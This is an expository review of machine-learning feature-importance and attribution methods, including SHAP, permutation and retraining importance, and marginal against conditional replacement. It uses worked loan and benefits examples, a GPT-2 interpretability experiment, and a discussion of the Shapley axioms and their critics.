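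Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can be important without an overall direction. In their example, a model's output depends on the square of one feature plus a multiple of another. The first feature's values are spread evenly around zero, and both high and low values raise the output. Its SHAP values can therefore be very large even though its weight in the best-fitting weighted sum is zero. A risk score that rises for both very low and very high blood pressure could behave like this.

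They tested the table on random forests trained on seven datasets. For a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction and the fidelity was 0.98. For bicycle rentals, 36 per cent of the selected features had no clear direction and the fidelity was 0.40. A table might need both diagnostics, because for California house prices the weighted sum reproduced nearly 80 per cent of the variation, but resampling changed the weights by an average of 65 per cent of their overall size.

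The φ-table would show a conflict in the loan model but not explain it. With two features selected, it would list income first, with an importance of 5 against 1.188 for bankruptcy. But after Kim and colleagues' rescaling, bankruptcy would have the larger weight, at −0.77 against 0.64 for income. The fidelity would be perfect, so a poor fit couldn't be the cause. The two columns disagree because one averages absolute values and the other comes from minimising squared errors. With only one feature selected, bankruptcy would not appear at all, although a fidelity of 0.41 would show that something was missing. Kim and colleagues also caution that the confidence intervals and p-values don't account for the selection step.

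### Averages compared with the effects of removing a feature

The disagreements so far are about definitions, and checking them against an experiment requires measuring what each feature does. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured this by switching features off inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their features were 32,768 patterns of activity in one of the model's middle layers, rather than inputs such as income. These patterns came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active patterns from a large set.

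Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe, a classifier that used these patterns to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They computed SHAP values for the probe's output on each sentence and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP values for that sentence and the 20 with the largest averages. They set each feature to zero inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

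They used rank correlations to compare the attributions with these effects in two ways. In one, they ignored signs and checked whether larger attributions went with larger effects. In the other, they checked whether the signs and sizes together predicted which way the preference moved. They did all this with a linear probe and with a probe made from a small neural network.

| What the attributions predict | Features included | Probe | Per-sentence | Averaged |
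|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | All | Linear | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Size of effect | All | Neural | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size of effect | Active only | Linear | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of effect | Active only | Neural | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of effect | All | Linear | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Direction of effect | All | Neural | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction of effect | Active only | Linear | 0.14 | −0.31 |
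| Direction of effect | Active only | Neural | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all the features included, the per-sentence attributions predicted size much better because they reflected which features were active. Many of the features with large averages were inactive in any given sentence, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features alone, the averages predicted size better with the neural probe, and the difference with the linear probe was not statistically significant. The per-sentence attributions still predicted direction better with both probes, though their correlations were weak.

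Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. Their result may have more to do with the kind of average they used, which kept the signs, so positive and negative values could cancel. With the linear probe, each average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the 2,000 sentences and in 100 comparison sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. All 100 test sentences share one set of averages, so a chance pattern in the signs could recur from sentence to sentence and look highly significant.

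A separate test of 116 features, which increased each feature's activity instead of removing it, supports this reading. The linear probe's weights, which are also the same for every sentence, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for the averaged SHAP values. A whole-model score can evidently keep some information about direction. The study did not test the usual average of absolute values.

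The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task. The SHAP attributions were for the probe's output, while the interventions measured changes in GPT-2's choice of words, so an attribution could be right about the probe and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. Across all the tests Xie and Al-Moubayed ran, most of the correlations between attributions and effects were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

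### Importance within regions

Averaging over everyone can hide differences between groups, and explaining each case separately can produce more explanations than anyone can read. Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO is a compromise based on retraining importance. The analyst calculates the rise in loss separately for each case, and a clustering algorithm groups cases for which the same features matter. Each case then receives the average importances of its group.

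In the loan model under squared error, removing bankruptcy raises the loss by 0.36 for people who have never been bankrupt and by about 3,528 for those who have. R-LOCO would separate these groups and give each a score that describes its members accurately. But the income records would score zero in both groups, as they do under ordinary retraining importance. If the lender deleted x2 first, income would score 25 in both groups.

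Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on artificial models that switch between formulas, where they knew which features each formula used. On the simplest model, 97 per cent of the features that R-LOCO ranked highest were correct, compared with 41 per cent for SHAP, 53 per cent for LIME and 50 per cent for ordinary retraining importance. On the most complicated model, R-LOCO's score fell to 67 per cent, but rose to 94 per cent when they supplied the correct groups. The comparison left out the features that controlled the switching, so it doesn't show how well the methods identify them.

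The method requires new choices: the performance measure, the clustering algorithm, the number of groups and the rule for assigning a new case to a group. In the second artificial model, the share of correct features ranged from 83 to 96 per cent as the number of groups varied from 2 to 20. The assignment rule can matter even more. The published rule compares a case's total distance to the members of each group, which favours small groups. In the loan model, it would put every applicant in the bankrupt group, which has only ten members in 1,000. Comparing average distances would avoid this.

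Some groups can't be found from losses. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when it is negative, where x1 and x2 are not the loan features. Removing either feature raises the squared loss by the same amount whether x1 is positive or negative, so the clustering algorithm can't separate the two groups. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording whether each removal raises or lowers the prediction.

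Borgonovo and colleagues call analyses between the local and global levels "glocal". They recommend plotting the single-case scores before averaging them into Shapley effects, so that an analyst can see where a feature matters. They applied this to a neural network that predicted medical insurance premiums for 986 people from ten features. Age had the largest Shapley effect overall, but among people aged 30 to 40, organ transplant history had the largest.

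The choice of group may account for part of this change. People between 30 and 40 differ little in age, so age can't explain much of the variation among them. The loan model is an extreme case, since bankruptcy has no importance when bankrupt applicants are compared only with each other. If the lender instead compares them with all applicants and averages their single-case scores, bankruptcy gets about 3,528. An analyst who reports importance for a group therefore has to say whether its members are compared with each other or with everyone.

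## Should importance describe the model or the data?

The loan formula never uses x2, the duplicate income record, yet x2 has scored as high as x1 under some methods and zero under others. The main reason is that methods differ in how they fill in a feature they have removed. Marginal replacement ignores the person's other features, while conditional replacement takes them into account. Analysts have to choose between the two both when they score a whole model and when they explain one prediction.

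### Marginal and conditional replacement

Let S be the set of features that keep the applicant's values, x_S, and let X_R be the rest, which the method has removed. The average output is then one of the following:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

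For an applicant with a stable income, the average score is 64.4 before the calculation reveals anything. Under marginal replacement, revealing x2 = 1 doesn't change the average, because x1 still comes from a random applicant. Under conditional replacement, x1 comes only from people with x2 = 1, all of whom have a stable income, so the average rises to 69.4. Revealing x1 afterwards adds nothing, so x2 gets all 5 points. In the orders that reveal x1 first, x1 gets the 5 points and x2 gets nothing, so each record averages +2.5. For someone without a stable income, marginal replacement gives −5 to x1 and 0 to x2, while conditional replacement gives −2.5 to each.

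Whole-model scores divide in the same way:

| Score in the loan model | Replacement | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, applicant with a stable income | Marginal | +5 | 0 |
| SHAP values, applicant with a stable income | Conditional | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | Marginal | 50 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | Conditional | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, squared error | Marginal | 25 | 0 |
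| SAGE, squared error | Conditional | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The conditional form of permutation importance shuffles x1 only among people with the same x2 and x3. These people also have the same x1, so shuffling changes nothing and the score is zero. Conditional replacement gives the two identical records equal credit in every row, but that can mean half the credit each or none for either.

### The causal argument for marginal replacement

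*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal replacement with a causal argument. It separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. In the world, a steady job may produce both income records, and characteristics may affect one another in ways that nobody understands. Inside the computer, the entered numbers cause the output and don't affect each other. To find what x2 contributes, one can therefore imagine setting its entered value while the other entries keep their usual distribution, which gives the marginal formula. Learning that an applicant has x2 = 1 is different, because it also reveals that x1 = 1, and conditional replacement credits x2 with that information.

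If this is correct, Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong definition for SHAP, but their approximation of it calculates the right quantity. Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They calculated both kinds of Shapley value for linear models and compared them with a "true" attribution, which they defined as a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal replacement gives exactly this attribution for a linear model, so conditional replacement was bound to do worse whenever features were correlated.

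Hancox-Li and Kumar place Sundararajan and colleagues on the same side of the debate, partly because of a requirement called implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, an attribution method must give them equal attributions, however differently they work internally. Training can produce different internal weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues did not want explanations to depend on which weights it happened to produce. The requirement excludes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network's layers in a way that depends on how the network is built.

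Both versions of SHAP satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the model's outputs and the distribution of the data, so this requirement does not rule out conditional replacement. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that a feature the function doesn't use get zero importance, and conditional replacement fails that requirement.

Implementation invariance requires equal attributions only for models that agree on all inputs. The loan formulas with 10·x1 and 10·x2 agree for every real applicant but not for someone with contradictory records, so their attributions may differ. Under marginal replacement, an applicant with a stable income gets +5 for x1 from one formula and +5 for x2 from the other. Under conditional replacement, both formulas give +2.5 for each record. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) counts this agreement as an advantage of conditional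 replacement, arguing that models that behave identically on real cases should have the same explanation.

### Cases that never occur

Marginal replacement often runs the model on combinations of features that don't exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In the loan model, an extreme case, every shuffle that changes an applicant's x1 makes it inconsistent with x2, so the entire permutation importance of 50 comes from applicants who don't exist.

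This may matter because models don't always predict sensibly in such cases. Hooker and Mentch tested this with simulated data from a formula with ten features, five of which had a weight of 1. In one version, two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. The five still ranked about equally in linear models. But in random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct for every kind of model.

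The forests went wrong because almost no training case had a high value for one of the correlated features and a low value for the other. For such a case, a decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that its splits group with it, and those may be quite different from it. Neural networks trained on different samples also disagreed most on such cases. The rise in loss after a shuffle therefore partly measures how badly a model extrapolates.

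Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling or retraining instead. These methods do not recover the formula's weights either. In a linear model, the conditional permutation importance of a feature under squared error is about

2 × (weight)² × (variance of the feature given the other features)

If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, each keeps only 19 per cent of its variance once the other is fixed. Each feature's conditional importance is therefore about a fifth of its ordinary permutation importance, and it can rank below an independent feature with a much smaller weight.

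In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) renew the objection and propose three remedies, including a conditional form of permutation importance. They report that the three remedies reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

Even weak correlations between features can disturb importance rankings. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino simulated data with 50 features, first independent and then with a typical correlation of about 0.2. They trained four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods, including SHAP and permutation importance, and repeated this 500 times. With independent features, the methods ranked the top features almost perfectly. With correlated features, the typical rank correlation with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and was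 negative in some runs.

But their "true order" comes from the weights in the formula that generated the data. If a forest relied on a feature that was only correlated with an important one, a method that reported this accurately would have been rated lower. The experiment shows that such importance scores are a poor guide to how the data arose, but it is weaker evidence that they misdescribe the models.

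Conditional replacement avoids impossible cases, but it requires a distribution that is usually unknown (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). The obvious estimate averages over people in the data who share the applicant's values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this fails when values such as exact incomes are unique. Each feature alone then identifies the applicant, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the attribution, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share.

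A linear model trained on data from 442 people with diabetes ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional replacement gave credit to all seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Averaging over people with similar rather than equal feature values helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

Supposedly impossible cases can also occur in practice. A clerk's mistake could give an applicant x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Conditional replacement then can't compute an average, because no past applicant has both values.

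### Setting one feature to its average

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the two kinds of replacement suit different purposes. In their view, marginal replacement is "true to the model" and suits people who want to know how a particular model works, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" and suits people who are using a model to learn about the world. They support each half with an experiment.

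The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default and calculated both kinds of Shapley value for each applicant. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the averages for all applicants. After each replacement they measured the predicted log odds of default, a scale on which the output of logistic regression is a weighted sum of the features. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

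This result was almost guaranteed because the log odds are a weighted sum. Setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's marginal attribution, so no other ranking could have lowered the log odds faster. Chen and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. The experiment shows what marginal attributions measure, but it doesn't show that applicants need that information.

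Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that most applicants can't change one feature of their finances without changing others, and that credit data are probably highly correlated. They single out the paper's remark that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI. In their view, this remark reveals an implicit epistemic value, a preference for understanding a model apart from the circumstances in which people use it.

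The objection undermines the experiment more than it supports conditional replacement, because a correlation between two features doesn't show whether changing one will change the other. Older applicants may tend to ask for larger loans, but an applicant who asks for a smaller loan is still the same age.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an alternative in which changing a feature also changes whatever that feature causes. The loan model's attributions then depend on where the records come from. If a job produces both records separately, changing x2 doesn't change x1, so x2 gets zero. If the lender fills in x1 by copying x2, changing x2 also changes x1 and therefore the score, so each record gets ±2.5. Cickovic and Serafino point out that most practical projects lack the causal knowledge this method needs.

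For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from people with leukaemia and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 of the genes and some noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear method that tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the others, and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley values. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking than with the marginal one, because conditional Shapley values gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

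Marginal attributions worked about as well as conditional replacement when the model was an Elastic Net, a similar method that spreads weight among correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A drawback of spreading credit in this kind of research is that a gene with no effect on the response gets credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

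### Checking a model for discrimination

A defender of marginal replacement can reply to Hancox-Li and Kumar that an auditor sometimes needs to know which features the model's formula uses. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a rule that forbids a model from using a certain feature. Even if a model obeyed the rule, the feature could still get a large conditional attribution, which would lead the auditor to wrongly accuse the developer of breaking the rule.

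Conditional replacement can also make a biased model look less biased. Merrick and Taly show this with their model that recommends hiring every man and no woman. Half of all applicants are good lifters, all of them men. For a man who is a good lifter, marginal replacement gives the whole +0.1 to sex, but conditional replacement splits it equally between sex and lifting, although the model ignores lifting. An auditor would probably still notice the problem from the rejected women's explanations, in which conditional replacement gives −0.85 to sex and −0.05 to lifting.

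Yet marginal replacement can hide discrimination. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes how a developer could remove sex from a model's formula without changing its outputs for real people. The marginal attribution for sex would fall to zero, while the conditional attribution would not change. Swapping 10·x1 for 10·x2 in the loan model has the same effect on the attributions for x1.

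Marginal replacement can miss a disparity even when nobody intends to deceive, because it gives zero importance to anything that isn't an input. Cickovic and Serafino recount that in 2019 women appeared to receive lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although sex was not an input.

Conditional replacement, by contrast, can assign importance to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received a substantial attribution because it is correlated with the features that the model does use. They suggest using this to detect indirect reliance on a sensitive feature that a developer has left out, though they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation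 analysis could also do so.

Including body mass index also reduced the attributions of the other features. An analyst who uses conditional replacement can therefore change the explanation of a model by adding features that the model doesn't use.

An auditor who wants to know both what the formula uses and whose scores it lowers would benefit from calculating marginal and conditional attributions. If a feature has a large conditional attribution but a marginal attribution of zero, this suggests that the model is using a stand-in for it, but doesn't show whether anyone intended that.

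### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti and colleagues approach the disagreement from the other end. They ask what it would mean for a feature not to matter, which they call its "null importance", and distinguish four main answers:

- **Functional:** changing the feature never changes the model's output.
- **Statistical:** the feature carries no information about the outcome, either on its own or beyond what the other features provide.
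- **Risk-based:** removing the feature does not raise the lowest loss that a given class of models can achieve.
- **Causal:** changing the feature in the world would not change the distribution of outcomes.

Applied to the loan model, these definitions disagree about both income records but not about bankruptcy:

| Does the feature matter? | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Yes | No | Yes |
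| Statistical, on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical, given the other features | No | No | Yes |
| Risk-based | No | No | Yes |

The table leaves out the causal definition, because the applicants' records don't show what would happen to repayments if someone's income changed.

If somebody assigns a feature's values at random, two of the definitions coincide: the feature is causally irrelevant exactly when it is statistically irrelevant on its own. Suppose the lender sends payment reminders to a random half of its borrowers. The two groups differ only in the reminders and by chance, so in a large enough sample any difference in repayment must be an effect of the reminders. If there is no difference, the reminders have no effect on the overall pattern of repayment. The lender can't draw the same conclusion about income, which nobody assigns at random.

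Definitions of importance can give different results when features are duplicated. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, X2 is a copy of X1 and the model outputs 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Neither feature adds information about the outcome once the other is known, so each is statistically irrelevant given the other. But both are functionally relevant, because changing either one alone changes the output. The version of the loan formula with 5·x1 + 5·x2 behaves the same way.

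Causal relevance can also differ from statistical relevance. If education affects repayment only by raising income, it adds no information once the lender knows a borrower's income. A programme that improved education would still change how many people repaid.

Raskutti and colleagues used simulated data to show that common methods follow different definitions. In one test, the data included three pairs of nearly identical features that determined the outcome and 12 irrelevant features. Permutation importance and integrated gradients, applied to the true formula, gave high scores to both members of each pair. Retraining importance gave the pairs scores about as small as the estimation errors in the irrelevant features' scores, so it failed to pick out the relevant features. A benchmark based on the formula would reward the first two methods for their high scores, while one that counted the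 second member of each pair as irrelevant would penalise them.

They extend the framework to fairness by asking in which sense a protected characteristic such as sex should be irrelevant. Demographic parity uses the statistical definition, since it requires predictions to be statistically independent of sex. Counterfactual fairness uses the causal definition. It requires that changing a person's sex, and whatever that change causes, would not change the distribution of predictions. A lending model that used occupation but not sex would satisfy the functional definition, but it could still fail both standards if men and women tended to have different jobs.

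## Do the axioms behind attribution methods suit every purpose?

Developers often argue for an attribution method by listing properties, called axioms, that any good method should have, and then proving that only their preferred method has them all. The best-known argument of this kind supports Shapley values.

### The Shapley axioms

Lloyd Shapley published the original theorem in 1953, about how to share a team's winnings among its players. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, restate its four axioms. Applied to features, they are:

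- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the starting point, such as the average output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. Linearity extends this to weighted sums.

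The proof starts with rules that output a fixed amount only if every feature in some group is present. Features outside the group get zero because they are null players. Features inside it get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency determines the size of the shares. Every other rule is a weighted sum of such rules, so additivity determines its scores too. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* add that without the null player axiom, symmetry or additivity, more than one method would qualify.

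Lundberg and Lee use a version of the axioms that replaces additivity with consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score must not fall. They conclude that any method other than Shapley values that explains a prediction as a sum of feature scores must violate local accuracy or consistency.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a similar list of axioms. These allow any method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally. But they acknowledge that Shapley values also qualify if a method may average over several paths. Each theorem therefore shows that a method is unique only within a particular set of methods.

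The Shapley theorem also does not specify how to fill in missing features. Its axioms apply only after someone has decided what the model outputs when some features are missing, so marginal and conditional replacement both satisfy all four, even though they divide the credit for the two income records differently.

### Why additivity seems natural

Additivity looks obvious in a model that sums the separate effects of independent features. As in the loan model, each feature's contribution is the same whatever order the features are revealed in, so nobody has to decide how to divide a joint effect.

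*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows that, without additivity, a method could satisfy the other three axioms by giving zero to null players and dividing the rest equally among the other features. The bankrupt applicant with a stable income scores 54.4 points below average. This method would give the bankruptcy and the stable income −27.2 each, even though the stable income raised the score.

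The paper argues that Shapley values are just as uninformative about models that multiply features. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output whatever its value. For example, inputs of 2 and 50 give an output of 100, and each gets 50. Equal shares are defensible because setting either input to its average of zero would make the output zero. But raising the first input by 1 would add 50 to the output, while raising the second by the same amount would add only 2.

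### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose two benefits offices check the same two certificates. The strict office pays a claimant 100 only if both are valid, and the lenient office pays 100 if at least one is. A claimant with two valid certificates gets 100 from either office, and the baseline, a claimant with none, gets nothing.

At the strict office, the first certificate in either order adds nothing and the second adds 100. At the lenient office, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each certificate a Shapley value of 50 at both offices.

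| For each certificate | Strict office | Lenient office |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 |
| Loss if it expires and the other stays valid | 100 | 0 |
| Gain if a claimant with neither obtains it | 0 | 100 |

The scores of 50 and 50 don't show that a claimant whose certificate is about to expire will lose everything at the strict office and nothing at the lenient one.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 100 and symmetry requires them to be equal, so any method with those two properties gives 50 and 50, whether or not it satisfies additivity. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a version of the strict rule to show why sharing is a problem. Each player is essential, so each can claim the whole amount, but the amount can't cover every claim.

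Changing how a method summarizes the contributions would not help either. Harel and colleagues describe marginal contribution importance (MCI), which uses a feature's largest contribution instead of its average and would give each certificate 100 at both offices. MinShap, which Raskutti and colleagues discuss, uses the smallest contribution and would give each certificate 0 at both. Each certificate contributes 0 in one order and 100 in the other, so the offices' rules differ only in which contribution comes first, and the average, the largest and the smallest all ignore that difference.

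The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer explanations that name necessary causes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* repeats an example about a species of beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Only the temperature is necessary, since either mutation is enough. For a beetle with the right temperature and both mutations, compared with one with none of these, the Shapley values are two-thirds for temperature and one-sixth for each mutation. Ranking the necessary cause first counts in the method's favour, but a reader could take one-sixth to mean that removing one mutation would have a small effect, when it would have none.

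An attribution score can mislead someone who wants to act on it, even when the model has only one feature and there is no credit to divide. The same paper gives the example of a model with output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so their attribution for x is +2. They might take the positive score as a reason to raise x, but 2 is the maximum output and any change to x would lower it.

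### A score of zero

The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never contributes, but a feature can also score zero because its contributions cancel out.

Suppose a lender gives 10 points for a credit card and 30 for a mortgage, but deducts 20 from anyone who has both. An applicant with both scores 20. If the baseline is someone with neither, the card adds 10 points when it comes first and removes 10 when it comes after the mortgage. Its Shapley value is the average of these, which is 0, and the mortgage's is 20. Cancelling the card would raise the score to 30, but an applicant who saw the card's value of 0 might conclude that it made no difference.

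Raskutti and colleagues point out that such cancellation is possible with causal Shapley values, but they don't claim it is common in practice. An exact zero requires a coincidence. Partial cancellation may be a more frequent problem, since it makes a feature's score small and analysts often ignore low-ranked features. Cancellation can't happen if the scores divide up the best achievable predictive performance, because an extra feature never makes the best possible rule worse.

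Several papers reject Shapley values for explanation altogether. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can get a score of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the approach is "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the calculation includes sets of features it should leave out.

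A defender could reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that early advocates had promised a value of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. These examples don't violate the axiom itself, which covers only features that add nothing to any set. In Amoukou and Brunel's switching model, x3 does add something to at least one set. But the papers are right that the promise, as most people would read it, is false.

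### The charge of universality

Hancox-Li and Kumar object that developers call such properties "desirable" without saying for whom or for what purpose. They think this reveals a preference for universality, the idea that one set of principles should apply to every explanation. They contrast this idea with the view, held by feminist philosophers of science such as Donna Haraway, that people always know things from a particular social position and that no single perspective is complete.

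Their main example is the requirement that scores add up. They argue that it comes from linear models, where a score also shows what would happen if one feature changed. Developers then extend it to models with complicated interactions, starting from what is mathematically tractable instead of from what users need. (Tractable doesn't mean quick to compute here. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, warn that estimating whole-model Shapley values can require refitting a model thousands of times.)

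Part of this criticism goes too far, because efficiency doesn't assume that a model adds up separate effects, and the scores of 50 and 50 add up to the correct total for both benefits offices. The error is to treat 50 as the effect of losing one certificate. This error is realistic, since Hancox-Li and Kumar cite research in which data scientists trusted SHAP's charts but couldn't describe them accurately.

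They also criticise universal benchmarks, because researchers who compete on a few fixed tests may neglect users whose needs the tests leave out. One measure they discuss, faithfulness, replaces different sets of features with baseline values and correlates each set's total score with the resulting change in the output. For the claimant with two valid certificates, there are four sets, including the empty one. The correlation is 0.82 at both offices, and no other pair of scores could do better. A benchmark based on this measure would therefore mark down every explanation of these rules because the certificates interact. It would also give the same mark to scores of 100 and 100, which do show the strict office's claimant how much they would lose if a certificate expired, because doubling all the scores doesn't change a correlation.

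User studies support the idea that a method's usefulness depends on the task. Hancox-Li and Kumar cite one in which SHAP did little to help data scientists notice obvious problems in their data and another in which its explanations matched human intuition well. A method could therefore match intuition well and still do little to help data scientists find such problems.

### Doubts about the axioms

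Game theorists had doubts about the axioms long before anyone applied them to machine learning. Hancox-Li and Kumar quote one textbook that calls the axioms "mathematically convenient" and another that calls them "not so innocent". The doubts centre on additivity, since it isn't clear what it means to add two unrelated games.

Later theorems answer much of this. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms need to hold only for games built from parts of the game in question, so nobody has to add unrelated games. Basteck and Huettner do without additivity and instead require that a group of players can't increase its total share by moving credit among its members or by lowering its own worth. Their example is a drug company that wants a health model to show large effects for its treatments. Under the first requirement, the company can't inflate the treatments' total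 score by redefining features so that credit only shifts from one treatment to another.

An even stricter requirement would also cover manipulation that changes what outsiders contribute. Basteck and Huettner prove that equal division is the only method that satisfies this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry. An axiom that sounds like sensible protection can therefore lead to a useless method. In the loan model, equal division would give −18.1 points to each of the bankrupt applicant's three records, including the one the formula never uses.

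The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman raise different objections. They question why a score should depend on every subset of the features, when most subsets make poor models, and why importance should add up when features interact. They also object that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a retraining score is the rise in loss when the model is retrained without the feature.

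They propose other axioms for whole-model importance. A feature should score zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on it, correlations between features should not affect its score, and in a linear model the score should equal the square of the feature's weight. They recommend a compromise that satisfies the last axiom: retraining importance under squared error, divided by the variance the feature has left once the other features are known. In the loan model, bankruptcy scores 3,600 however rare it is, because the formula deducts 60 points for it and the score is the square of 60. That might suit someone studying the formula but not a lender worried about total losses. For the two income records, the score is undefined because the calculation is zero divided by zero.

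Other sets of axioms lead to other methods. MCI, for example, is also the only method that satisfies its own set. Under squared error, it gives each income record the full 25 points and bankruptcy 35.64, so the scores add up to 85.64 although there is only 60.64 of variance to explain. This violates efficiency, but it prevents a scientist from overlooking a feature just because another carries the same information. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) regards completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity, which is close to the axiom that game theorists trusted least. *ESENSC* (2026) offers another axiomatic alternative to SHAP, designed to be faster to compute.

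Some attractive properties cannot be combined. Harel and colleagues consider the requirement that a model that predicts perfectly should have the same importance scores as the data. They prove that this requirement is compatible with SHAP's axioms only if every set of features has a value of zero. A perfect model may use only one of two identical features, even though the data give no reason to favour either.

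### In defence of axioms

These conflicts are also a reason to state axioms openly. Sarpong and Commey write that when two methods give different results for a prediction, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers. Stating the axioms lets people debate that preference directly, and a proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every dataset. The efficiency and symmetry axioms, for example, make it much easier to see that every method satisfying both must give 50 and 50 at the two benefits offices.

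Axioms also give researchers a way to judge a method other than by whether its output looks right. An odd explanation may come from a bad method, or from a good method applied to a bad model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every test they could think of failed to separate the two. For example, a test might reward a method for placing importance inside a box that someone has drawn around a butterfly. But a network may use the surroundings to recognise the butterfly, and a method that reported this would score lower. Hancox-Li and Kumar accept this as an understandable reason for using axioms. Lundberg and Lee also use axioms, but they recommend SHAP partly because it agreed better with human intuition in user studies.

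A third reply is that analysts can keep the axioms and report more numbers, such as an interaction score. For the two certificates, this score is the payment with both, minus the payments with each one alone, plus the payment with neither. It is +100 at the strict office, which requires both certificates, and −100 at the lenient office, which accepts either one. The score and the effects of each certificate alone still add up to the payment of 100, since those effects are 0 and 0 at the strict office and 100 and 100 at the lenient one. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the certificates, so each certificate gets 50 at both offices and the difference between the offices is lost.

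Interaction scores solve the problem for two features, but a model with 20 features has 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. Someone has to choose which interactions to report, and the axioms don't determine which ones a particular reader needs.

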